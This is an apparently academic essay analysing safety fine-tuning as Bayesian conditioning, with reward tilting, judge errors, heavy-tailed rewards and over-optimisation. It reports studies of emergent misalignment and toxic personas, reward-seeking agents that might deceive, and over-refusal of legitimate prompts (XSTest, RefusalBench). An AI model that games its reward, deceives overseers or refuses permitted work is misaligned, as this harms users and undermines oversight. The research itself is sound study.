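The limit applies to the average over all prompts, and the same λ is used for every prompt. Suppose the base model is safe 99% of the time on ordinary prompts, which make up nine tenths of the total, and 10% of the time on dangerous prompts, which make up the rest. With no helpfulness reward, a limit of 1% harm overall requires a λ of about 4.4. The closest distribution to the base model that meets this limit is unsafe about once in 8,000 answers on the ordinary prompts and almost 10% of the time on the dangerous ones. Few people would call that safe on the dangerous prompts, where safety matters most.

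Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) object to average limits for a related reason: even small violations can be serious. *SafeDPO* instead requires that the model never give an unsafe answer. The optimal model then gives each safe answer y probability ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z and each unsafe answer probability zero. This optimum exists if the reference model's probability of a safe answer exceeds some fixed positive minimum on every prompt. Kim and colleagues also prove that if we instead subtract a penalty C from the reward of each unsafe answer, the optimum converges to this distribution in total variation as C grows.

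*BSO* starts from the same penalised reward and works with pairs of answers. For answers y and y′, the optimum satisfies

p(y)/p(y′) = [ref(y)/ref(y′)] × [helpfulness odds]^(1/β) × exp(−C(s(y) − s(y′))/β).

Here s is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and the helpfulness odds are the share of annotators who find y more helpful divided by the share who find y′ more helpful. Suppose y is unsafe and y′ is safe, the reference model gives both equally often, and 75% of annotators find y more helpful, so the odds are 3. With β = 0.5, the odds are squared, so helpfulness alone would make y nine times as likely as y′. Adding a penalty of C = 3.4 makes y a hundredth as likely as y′.

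These ratios, taken over all pairs, determine the whole distribution, so one can train a network by making its own ratios match them. This is called "density ratio matching", and it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Training is guaranteed to recover the optimum if the network has enough capacity to represent it. In practice, a very large C makes training numerically unstable, so the method uses a moderate C and edits the data. It marks the safe answer as preferred in pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and drops pairs in which both answers are unsafe.

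### How far claim 1 holds

Claim 1 was that the optimum of the training objective is the conditioned model or something near it. This is true for a yes/no safety reward with the base model as reference. The total variation distance between the optimum and the conditioned model is exactly the rate of unsafe answers that remains at the optimum. This distance depends on A as well as β, so within the same training run, the optimum can be close to the conditioned model on one prompt and far from it on another.

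Adding a helpfulness reward changes the distribution that training conditions. The optimum in *SafeDPO* is the reference model tilted towards helpful answers and then conditioned on the safety event S. Safe answers therefore keep their relative probabilities from the tilted model, which may differ greatly from those in the base model. Under an absolute ban on unsafe answers, the optimum is still an exact conditional distribution, but of the tilted model rather than the base model. Without a KL penalty, which some developers leave out, the objective does not favour the conditional distribution over other policies that earn the same reward, so the claim that training aims at conditioning fails.

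Even where claim 1 holds, it describes the optimum over all possible distributions. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that the problem is no longer convex when the search is over a network's parameters, and that the exact optimum may be out of reach. Adjusting the model and the harm penalty together can also cause oscillation. Too much harm raises the harm penalty, the model overcorrects, the penalty falls and harm returns. Standard guarantees often cover only the average over all training steps, but developers release the model from the last step. Li and colleagues damp the oscillation by having each update anticipate the next. They prove that the last model then converges to the optimum if it can be any distribution. For a network, they prove only that it gets within some distance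 of the optimum, which depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

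## Whether the result is a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the evidence, and then rescales. The tilted model has the same form, with the base probability a(y) multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and divided by Z. Calling safety fine-tuning a Bayesian update requires treating the base model as a prior, the judge's verdict as evidence, and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood of that evidence. The shared form does less to justify these assumptions than it seems to, and versions of the Bayesian reading differ in whether they predict behaviour on new prompts.

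### An event to condition on

The probability of an event cannot exceed 1, but exp(r/β) does whenever the reward is positive. Korbak avoids the problem by assuming that the reward is never positive. He introduces a yes/no variable O, for "optimality", sets its probability given an answer to exp(r(y)), and derives the tilted model from Bayes' rule. Subtracting the maximum reward r_max brings any reward with an upper limit into this form:

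P(O|y) = exp((r(y) − r_max)/β).

The total probability P(O) is then Z·exp(−r_max/β), and Bayes' rule gives

P(y|O) = a(y) exp((r(y) − r_max)/β) / P(O) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

This is exactly the tilted model. One could sample from it by drawing an answer y from the base model and keeping it with probability P(O|y). With a safe/unsafe reward, this procedure keeps every safe answer and keeps an unsafe one with probability exp(−λ). If the base model is safe 10% of the time and the target is 90%, exp(−λ) is 1/81 and one draw in nine is kept. As β goes to 0, the probability of keeping an unsafe answer also goes to 0, and O becomes the safety event S.

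The construction works only if the reward has an upper limit, because conditioning on O multiplies an answer's probability by at most 1/P(O). An unlimited reward would multiply some answers' probabilities by more than any fixed factor.

However, a similar construction works for almost any distribution q. If the ratio q(y)/a(y) has a maximum M, we can define P(O|y) = q(y)/(M·a(y)), and conditioning on O then gives q. Even a model that always gives the first of the five answers is a posterior, because it is the base model conditioned on "the answer is the first one". So the existence of a suitable event doesn't distinguish good training from mode collapse. The word "inference" doesn't mean much here unless something other than the outcome of training determines what O is.

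Korbak gives an example in which the result is a Bayesian update. If the reward r is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then exp(r/β) is that probability, and the tilted model is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. With β = 0.5, the likelihood would be the square of that probability, as if two independent judges each had to pass the text.

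### Objections to the Bayesian reading

In ordinary inference, the likelihood describes how the evidence arose, but here the designer picks β, so two developers with the same base model and the same verdicts can arrive at different posteriors. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view currently gives limited guidance on such settings. β could be given a meaning by basing it on the judge's reliability. If a judge passes 90% of safe answers and 1% of unsafe ones, a pass multiplies the odds of safety by 90, which corresponds to λ = 4.5 and β = 0.22. But a developer who picks β for the best trade-off between safety and fluency isn't measuring the judge's reliability.

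It's also unclear what anyone has observed. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the model is optimal for the reward, which developers want but haven't seen. Conditioning on this assumption is more like supposing than learning, because it means working out what the answers would be like if they were all acceptable. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the objection doesn't change the formula.

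Conditioning on the same event twice has the same effect as conditioning once, but tilting by the same reward a second time changes the distribution again. If each round of tilting multiplies the odds of a safe answer by 9, a base rate of 10% becomes 50% after one round and 90% after two. The second round is a Bayesian update only if it brings new evidence, such as another independent verdict.

Another objection is that a distribution over text need not be a belief. When a base model gives an answer probability 0.22, this is most naturally a prediction about what text follows such a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues treat the distribution as a belief. They compare the process that collects training text to a camera pointed at the world, and the model to a predictor of what the camera will show. On that view, a prompt is an observation. But a deployed assistant's answer is also an action that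 affects its reader. Dymetman avoids the issue by describing penalised training as matching a target distribution, which makes sense whether or not the probabilities are beliefs.

Training a model to act safely can differ from conditioning it on a safe outcome when the model interacts with something it doesn't control. Suppose a model can either answer from a vetted source, which is always safe, or pass on the output of an outside search tool, which is safe half the time. The base model does each equally often. If we condition the whole exchange on safety, the model still uses the search tool a third of the time, because we have also conditioned on the tool's output being safe. Penalised training can't change the tool, so its optimum depends on the average reward of each action. At β = 0.1, that optimum uses the search tool less than 1% of the time, so training here makes the model more cautious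 than conditioning on a safe outcome would.

Some alignment researchers think the KL penalty is only an aid to optimisation. They argue that a model should give the answer that looks best given what it has learned, and that choosing at random among worse answers is no improvement. Developers who want ten different drafts could reward variety directly. On this view, the penalty keeps the model exploring and slows its changes so that the reward model can keep up. An algorithm that limits the size of each training step might do the same without a penalty.

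Korbak and colleagues reply that a full distribution is useful even to someone who wants one answer, because it lets a developer measure the model's uncertainty. The most probable output is also often poor, and methods that use the whole distribution can improve on it. In his later thesis, Korbak adds a safety argument. Developers can never be sure their reward is right, but human text contains a lot of information about what people want, so keeping the model's output close to that text guards against strange ways of earning reward.

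How well this answers the critics depends on what the system is for. Closeness to human text is valuable in itself for a model meant to report what people know, while for a model meant to make decisions it is a precaution against a faulty reward. Such a precaution is a good reason to keep the penalty, but it hardly shows that the result is a correct posterior, since a faulty reward also gives a faulty likelihood.

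Bai and colleagues found that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues also mention as one their account had yet to explain. Tilted models show this pattern when λ is small, because the gain in reward is then about λ times the variance of the reward, and the divergence is about half of λ² times the same variance. This fits the idea that training moves through a series of tilted models, though other paths could produce a similar curve.

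### Whether the order of updates matters

Someone who learns two facts should end up with the same beliefs whichever fact comes first. Successive tilts also give the same result in either order if each round uses the previous round's result as its reference model, as in Korbak's picture of training as layers. This is because each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If the second round instead measures its penalty from the original base model, its optimum does not depend on the first reward.

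Demands that a type of answer reach a set rate behave differently from tilts. In the following example, a model has four possible answers. One tilt makes safe answers six times as likely relative to unsafe ones, and another makes polite answers twice as likely relative to curt ones. A developer could instead demand that 90% of answers be safe and 80% be polite, and meet each demand in turn by changing the distribution as little as possible, as measured by KL divergence. This is Jeffrey's rule.

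| Answer | Base model | Both tilts, in either order | 90% safe, then 80% polite | 80% polite, then 90% safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and polite | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.617 | 0.514 |
| Safe and curt | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.191 | 0.386 |
| Unsafe and polite | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.183 | 0.089 |
| Unsafe and curt | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| All safe answers | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.808 | 0.900 |
| All polite answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.603 |

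The demand applied last is always met, but applying it partly undoes the earlier one. Most of this base model's polite answers are unsafe, so raising the share of polite answers to 80% brings back some unsafe ones, and the share of safe answers falls from 90% to 81%. Alternating between the two demands many times would converge on a distribution that meets both. The exception is when both demands are 100%, because each update is then ordinary conditioning and the order doesn't matter.

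In practice, safety training can take either form. A stage with a fixed β targets a tilt. A stage imposes a demand if it continues until the model passes a safety threshold, or if it adjusts λ to meet a limit on harm. A later stage with a different target may undo part of that demand's effect.

### Conditioning answers or inferring an author

So far, each prompt has had its own update. A different kind of update concerns who is writing. Suppose that all of a base model's answers come from one of two characters. The careful one has prior probability 0.3 and answers safely 99% of the time. The careless one has prior probability 0.7 and answers safely 40% of the time. After n safe answers to different prompts, the odds that the author is the careful character are

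(0.3/0.7) × (0.99/0.40)^n.

One safe answer raises the careful character's probability from 0.3 to about 0.51, and ten raise it above 0.999. The chance of a safe answer to a new prompt rises from 58% before any evidence to 70% after one safe answer and 99% after ten, even if the new prompt is unrelated to the earlier ones.

Conditioning the answers prompt by prompt makes every answer to a training prompt safe, but the chance of a safe answer to a new prompt is still 58%, as if the model drew a new author for every prompt. Only the author-level reading predicts that safety transfers to new prompts, because under that reading one author answers them all.

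The penalised objective treats each prompt separately, so an author shared across prompts would have to come from how the network represents text and how gradient descent changes the network.

On the author-level reading, the model can also infer the wrong author. A third character might answer training prompts as safely as the careful one but be careless elsewhere. Safe answers to training prompts can never change the odds between the two, because both are equally likely to give those answers. Hubinger and colleagues make a related point about conditioning in general. A predictive model infers the hidden states most likely to have produced an observation, much as finding treasure tomorrow would imply that someone buried it earlier. But developers can condition only on what is observed, not on the hidden states themselves. They can select text that looks safe, and must then hope that the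 model infers a safe author.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

Hubinger and colleagues' RLHF conditioning hypothesis is that RLHF yields a conditioned predictive model. This is a claim about the trained network's internal workings. If it is true, developers can look for a conditional they think is safe and choose a reward that selects it. If training has instead produced an agent that pursues reward, changing the conditional gives no assurance of safety, since the agent may keep pursuing its objective, possibly by deception.

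They describe two ways the hypothesis could fail. In one, the result depends heavily on the path training takes. The network first predicts a very helpful person, which requires some machinery for modelling how people pursue goals. Gradient descent then adapts that machinery to choose the network's own outputs and discards the rest of what the network used for prediction.

In the other, training tends to find a simple solution whatever path it takes. A prompt supplies the condition without changing the network's parameters, but fine-tuning has to store it in them. A detailed condition such as "the answer comes from this particular kind of helpful assistant" may take more space to store than an agent with a simple goal that works out what will earn reward.

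Hubinger and colleagues think the hypothesis is more likely to hold if the outcome of training depends on its path, because fine-tuning then starts from a model that really is predictive. Mixing pretraining data into RLHF, or using a KL penalty, could help keep the model predictive.

Marks and colleagues discuss a similar view, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning". In their version, a pretrained model implicitly holds a distribution over hypotheses about the context of a text, including who wrote it, and each training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted it. They consider this view somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user says that a coin toss will decide whether the assistant gets a harmless or a harmful task, and the model has to continue the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the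 other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50% over many variants of the test. If fine-tuning only gave the model better evidence about the assistant's character, it shouldn't change the model's predictions about a coin toss.

Some internal features also appear only after fine-tuning, although one study that Marks and colleagues cite put these at less than 1% of the total. They also report evidence for the conditioning view. Fine-tuned models mostly continue text outside a dialogue as a base model would, and many features keep their meaning through fine-tuning. They suggest that the coin result could come from the Assistant's traits leaking into other text, which would be compatible with persona selection but not with a strict version of conditioning.

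### Emergent misalignment as a test

The best-known evidence for an author-level update is the insecure-code result described earlier, which Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, then counted misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected and 6% on 48 that they had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

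In a Bayesian update over possible authors, each unrequested vulnerability shifts the odds towards a bad author, because a careful programmer would rarely write one. When a teacher asks for vulnerable code, the odds hardly move, because good and bad programmers would both supply it.

The inferred author need not be malicious. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on archaic bird names led it to output the claim that the United States has 38 states. Both the names and the number fit a nineteenth-century author.

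*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same broad effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not cause it. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it does not depend on undoing that training. Reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers produced it too. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training may draw on a representation the model already has.

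They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. They trained it on pretraining text and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents.

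Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models, and changing single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Fine-tuning models on human-written documents connected with these features did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. This makes sense if the update is specifically about the assistant, because a document about a villain gives little evidence about the character who answers users' questions.

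Nadaf compares the inference account with a rival in which misalignment accumulates as a by-product of optimisation, because some of the changes that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour. Before any harmful training, Nadaf recorded how the internal activity of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct differed depending on whether a prompt described the speaker of the same words as reckless or cautious. Much of this difference was the same across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf blocked it throughout fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking an equally large random part of the activity had no effect. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects also increased broad misalignment, as expected if consistent behaviour across subjects is better evidence of character.

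These results favour inference, but less strongly than the drop to zero suggests. The block also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so there may have been little left to generalise. The experiment used only one model, which had already been instruction-trained, so it is unclear whether the structure came from pretraining. The contrast central to the original finding was also weak. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational purpose, but after 375 steps the models trained with the educational framing gave at least as many misaligned answers as the others.

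Researchers disagree about whether harmful training selects a coherent character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes stable dispositions that carry over between contexts and leave general capabilities intact. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that harmful training can damage a model's ability to tell characters apart. Models trained this way chose extreme ratings more often when they answered questionnaires in assigned roles, and their answers were less consistent when they repeated a role. An update about only the assistant's default character shouldn't make the model worse at portraying other people. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, so incoherence alone can't refute it.

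The speed of recovery is also hard to explain as a strict Bayesian update. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless samples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. If each example counts once, canceling 6,000 insecure samples would require each harmless one to carry about 30 times as much evidence. Yet a careless author also writes plenty of harmless answers, so these should be weak evidence against carelessness. It seems more likely that gradient descent gives extra weight to recent examples, which a Bayesian update about a fixed author would not do.

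Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured transfer more systematically by fine-tuning five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject and recording how often the behaviour appeared in that subject and in others. They converted each rate to probit units, the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that share of a bell curve lies. On this scale, models of different families and sizes fell close to one straight line for each pair of subjects. A line fitted to four models predicted the fifth well for sycophancy (median R² of 0.94) and less well for unsafe answers (0.67).

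Prompt-by-prompt conditioning predicts no transfer, so these lines are evidence against it. Sycophancy rates were about the same in new subjects as in the training subject, as they would be if one character were answering everywhere. Unsafe behaviour transferred less completely, and the amount depended on which layers the researchers trained. After training on medical advice, the slope for unsafe advice on do-it-yourself repairs was 0.63 when they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. The training answers supported the same conclusion about their author in both cases, so a Bayesian update on those answers would not have depended on the choice of layers.

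## Which event the model is conditioned on

No training procedure has direct access to the safety event S. Training relies on a judge, so it conditions the base model on a different event J, the set of answers that the judge passes. The formulas for S also hold for J, but a model that produces only answers in J is safe only to the extent that those answers are also in S.

### Judged safe and actually safe

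Suppose a base model gives unsafe answers to a prompt 90% of the time, and a judge passes every safe answer and 1% of the unsafe ones. The judge then passes 10% + 0.9% = 10.9% of the base model's answers, so the model conditioned on a pass, a(·|J), gives unsafe answers 0.9/10.9 = 8.3% of the time. Stronger optimisation can't lower this figure, because a(·|J) already earns the maximum reward on every answer. A developer who measured safety with the same judge would see a score of 100%.

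The share of unsafe answers among those that pass depends on the base model as much as on the judge. Passing the judge multiplies the odds that an answer is unsafe by 0.01 here, but those odds may start very high. If the base model were unsafe 99% of the time, 50% of the answers that passed the same judge would be unsafe. Adding a second judge with the same error rates would reduce the unsafe share from 8.3% to 0.09% if the two judges' mistakes were independent. It would change nothing if both judges made the same mistakes.

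The unsafe answers that the judge misses may not be a random sample of all unsafe answers. If the judge catches every insult but misses some subtly wrong medical advice, the 8.3% of answers that are still unsafe are all medical advice, and these answers are about nine times as common as in the base model.

The gap is an instance of a limit that Hubinger and colleagues describe for conditioning in general. In their example, a camera shows a diamond in a vault, but a thief may have taken the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose to narrow the gap by rewriting the training data. Most text would enter as "someone claimed x", with the source and date, and the plain statement "x" would be a hypothesis whose probability the model has to infer. One could then ask for the probability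 that an action causes harm, rather than the probability that someone would call it harmless. They specify what the rewriting must achieve but do not yet have a finished algorithm for it. The answer would still depend on whether the data contain enough evidence about the harm.

### How much a missed harm can grow

Conditioning does limit the damage from a faulty judge. Let C be any event with positive probability under the base model, and let E be any other event, such as "the answer gives a wrong dose". Then

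a(E|C) = a(E and C)/a(C) ≤ a(E)/a(C),

because the answers in both E and C are at most all the answers in E. The two sides are equal when E lies entirely inside C.

With C = J, no kind of harm can become more than 1/a(J) times as common as in the base model, and a harm that the judge always misses grows by exactly that factor. If the judge passes every safe answer, a(J) is at least A, so the factor is at most 1/A. If the judge also rejects half of the safe answers, the guarantee weakens. In the example, a(J) falls from 0.109 to 0.059 and the largest possible factor rises from 9 to 17. The limit also holds before training reaches its endpoint, because with a yes/no verdict, the tilted model multiplies the probability of each passed answer by less than 1/a(J) at every positive β.

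How reassuring this is depends on the prompt. If a missed harm occurs once in a million base-model answers, its rate after conditioning stays below one in 100,000 when a(J) is 0.109, but can reach one in a thousand when a(J) is 0.001.

In a 2016 workshop paper, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015), Jessica Taylor based a design for AI systems on the same inequality. She was addressing the danger of maximising a goal that leaves out something its designers care about. For instance, a system told to win money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its goal doesn't penalise one. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks the possible actions by expected score and draws one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take. This is the same as conditioning the base distribution on the event that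 the action is in the top q. Any side effect becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, and the average amount of any harm grows by at most the same factor, even if nobody thought to include that harm in the score.

A quantilizer fixes q in advance, so the factor is the same in every situation. Safety conditioning fixes the event, so the factor 1/a(J) varies by prompt and is largest where the base model is least safe. Choosing the best of n sampled answers has a similar guarantee, with a factor of at most n. In all three cases, the protection depends on selection being limited and the harm already being rare in the base distribution.

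*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about systems that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system of this kind leads to catastrophe, while simple or random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

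A limit on KL divergence does not give the same protection. The conditioned model in the example has a KL divergence of 2.22 nats from the base model and raises no answer's probability by more than a factor of about nine. Another distribution could raise a single one-in-a-billion answer to 10%, a factor of 100 million, with a divergence of only 1.75 nats. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay modest even when the ratio is huge for a few answers.

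### Rewards without an upper limit

Tilting by a reward with no upper limit puts no such cap on how much the probability of a missed harm can grow. Mroueh points out that most reward models are unbounded because their last layer can output any number. Whether this matters depends on how quickly high rewards become rare under the base model. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, the tilted model's rescaling constant Z is infinite for every positive λ, so the tilted model does not exist.

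Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty fails when the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, because some other distribution then has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes. Raising the probability of a reward above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, produces such a distribution. This adds at least about c to the average reward, however large t is. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased, and for a heavy tail this goes to zero as t grows.

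For example, suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and c is 10. The average reward rises by about 15 at any high threshold, but the divergence falls from 0.15 nats at t = 1,000 to 0.002 nats at t = 100,000. If the reward exceeded t with probability exp(−t) instead, the divergence would be about 10 nats at both thresholds.

Kwa and colleagues treat the measured reward as true value plus error. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value is not, a policy can get a very high reward from a tiny share of answers with extreme errors. Its other answers are nearly the same as the base model's, so its true value is no better. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

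They also study conditioning directly, by requiring the measured reward to exceed a threshold and then raising the threshold. Suppose error and true value are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the average true value returns to that of the base model as the threshold rises, because a very high score almost always comes from an extreme error. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. The inequality for a(E|C) holds in both cases, but it only limits how much the probability of harm can grow and doesn't ensure that the selected answers are good. It also weakens as the threshold rises, because a(C) shrinks.

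Whether the judge's errors are independent of an answer's true value matters a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a bell curve. The judge scores every answer exactly except middling ones, whose scores contain large random errors that average to zero. The highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, so raising the threshold no longer selects better answers.

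To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve in most of their tests, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have required 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. This is fairly good evidence that the two models were light-tailed, though the search covered very few of the possible texts.

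A yes/no verdict avoids the problem, as does any reward with an upper limit, but a limited reward ignores differences beyond the limit. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system with capped rewards, which has no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. A yes/no safety judge similarly scores a mildly rude answer and a dangerous one as equally bad.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the divergence instead of the reward. The Rényi divergence of order α is

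(1/(α−1)) × log[average of (q(y)/a(y))^(α−1) over q].

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α goes to 1. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio between the tuned model's probability for an answer and the base model's. Orders above 1 therefore give large ratios more weight than KL does. For a conditioned model, every order gives −log a(J), because all its answers have the same ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence keeps the gain in reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. The best distribution under the limit gives zero probability to answers below some score and weights the rest by a power of how far they exceed it. Under a KL limit, the weights are exponential in the score. If the limit on the Rényi divergence is at least −log of the base model's probability for the top-scoring answers,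 the base model conditioned on those answers is optimal, which is a(·|J) when the score is a yes/no verdict. In training runs with deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, higher orders kept the measured reward closer to a trusted one than KL did.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising against an imperfect reward model affects the true quality of answers. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

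The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and α and β are fitted constants (β is not the penalty weight here). The best-of-n formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit.

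Independent, light-tailed errors would slow the rise in true quality but not reverse it. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors and quality were linked in these experiments, so that the answers the proxy overrated most were often poor. With a graded score, increasing n or λ amounts to conditioning on a smaller set of top-scoring answers, and the guarantee weakens as that set shrinks.

The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train directly on preference pairs. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, and the decline remained after correcting for answer length.

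Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a model move. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. In their theory, the rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The data therefore carry no information about answers that were never compared, and the optimal strategy is to pick the highest-reward answer among the compared ones that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of m such draws grows as the square root of log m.

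Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while M explained 57.1%. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the fact that the peak gain grows slowly with M. The results were similar when they used tilting instead of best-of-n sampling.

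They recommend a KL limit that grows with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Conditioning requires a KL divergence of −log a(J), so if one answer in 1,000 passes on a prompt, this rule would require on the order of 1,000 relevant comparisons. This is only a rough guide, since their theory concerns graded rewards rather than yes/no verdicts.

### One answer or a whole conversation

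Even with a perfect judge, we have to specify what is being judged. Suppose a base model's first reply to a user is general half the time and detailed half the time, and both kinds of reply are harmless. The user asks the same follow-up question either way. The model's second reply is safe 95% of the time after a general first reply and 20% after a detailed one.

If we condition each reply separately, the first reply is still general half the time, and the second is always safe. If we condition on the whole conversation being safe, the first reply is general 83% of the time, because general replies more often lead to safe conversations. Both models are always safe, but conditioning each reply separately moves the model further from the base model (0.83 nats compared with 0.55), because it forces a safe ending on conversations that would probably have ended unsafely.

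The example keeps the user's messages fixed because conditioning on the whole conversation would also make conversations where the user asks nothing dangerous more likely, and the model can't control what users ask.

Developers also choose whether to condition the answers to each prompt separately or to condition prompts and answers jointly. In the earlier mixture, nine tenths of prompts are ordinary, with 99% safe answers, and one tenth are dangerous, with 10% safe answers. Conditioning each prompt separately leaves this mixture of prompts unchanged. Joint conditioning keeps only the safe pairs, which reduces the share of dangerous prompts from 10% to 1.1%. Its average KL divergence from the base model is lower, at 0.10 nats against 0.24, but only because it achieves part of its safety by removing dangerous prompts, which a deployed model can't do.

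The two versions give the same distribution of answers to any given prompt, so the difference matters mainly when a network is trained on the filtered data. Drawing one answer per prompt and keeping the acceptable ones is joint conditioning, and it leaves few examples of the prompts where the network most needs training. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), on training a model to refuse harmful political requests, generating a single answer per prompt lost 8,009 prompts, nearly 20% of the pool. A method designed to keep the difficult prompts failed on only 79.

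### Refusal or safe completion

Many developers have trained models to refuse, which is a narrower event than being harmless. Suppose that 2% of a base model's answers to a dangerous prompt are refusals, 8% are harmless in other ways and 90% are harmful. Conditioning on harmlessness gives a model that refuses 20% of the time and has a divergence of 2.30 nats from the base model, whereas conditioning on refusal gives one that always refuses and increases the divergence to 3.91 nats.

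The difference is larger on harmless prompts. Conditioning on harmlessness changes almost nothing there, so the model should refuse about as often as before. Refusal training seems to work differently. In *Safety for Whom?*, training Qwen3-8B on political refusals reduced its average rate of unsafe responses on broader tests from 26% to 0.14%. It also raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, from 2% to 74%. Conditioning only the answers to political prompts would have changed neither rate. The network apparently learned a general tendency to refuse, which made it safer but also made it refuse more safe prompts.

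Over-refusal is also common in leading models. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested them on biology research prompts, and three refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. Across all prompts, including risky ones, the refusal rate was 30%, or 47% counting partial answers and failures to respond.

OpenAI changed its target event with GPT-5. Its earlier refusal training taught models to either comply fully or refuse, depending on whether the prompt suggested that the user meant harm. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how this can fail with an example in which OpenAI's o3 gave a detailed answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks but refused a more suspicious wording that asked for the same information. The newer method, safe completion, applies the safety test to the answer instead. The model may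 give general information on a sensitive subject but must leave out details that would make harm materially easier. The prompt still matters somewhat, since the policy calls for a refusal when a user states a clear intent to cause harm.

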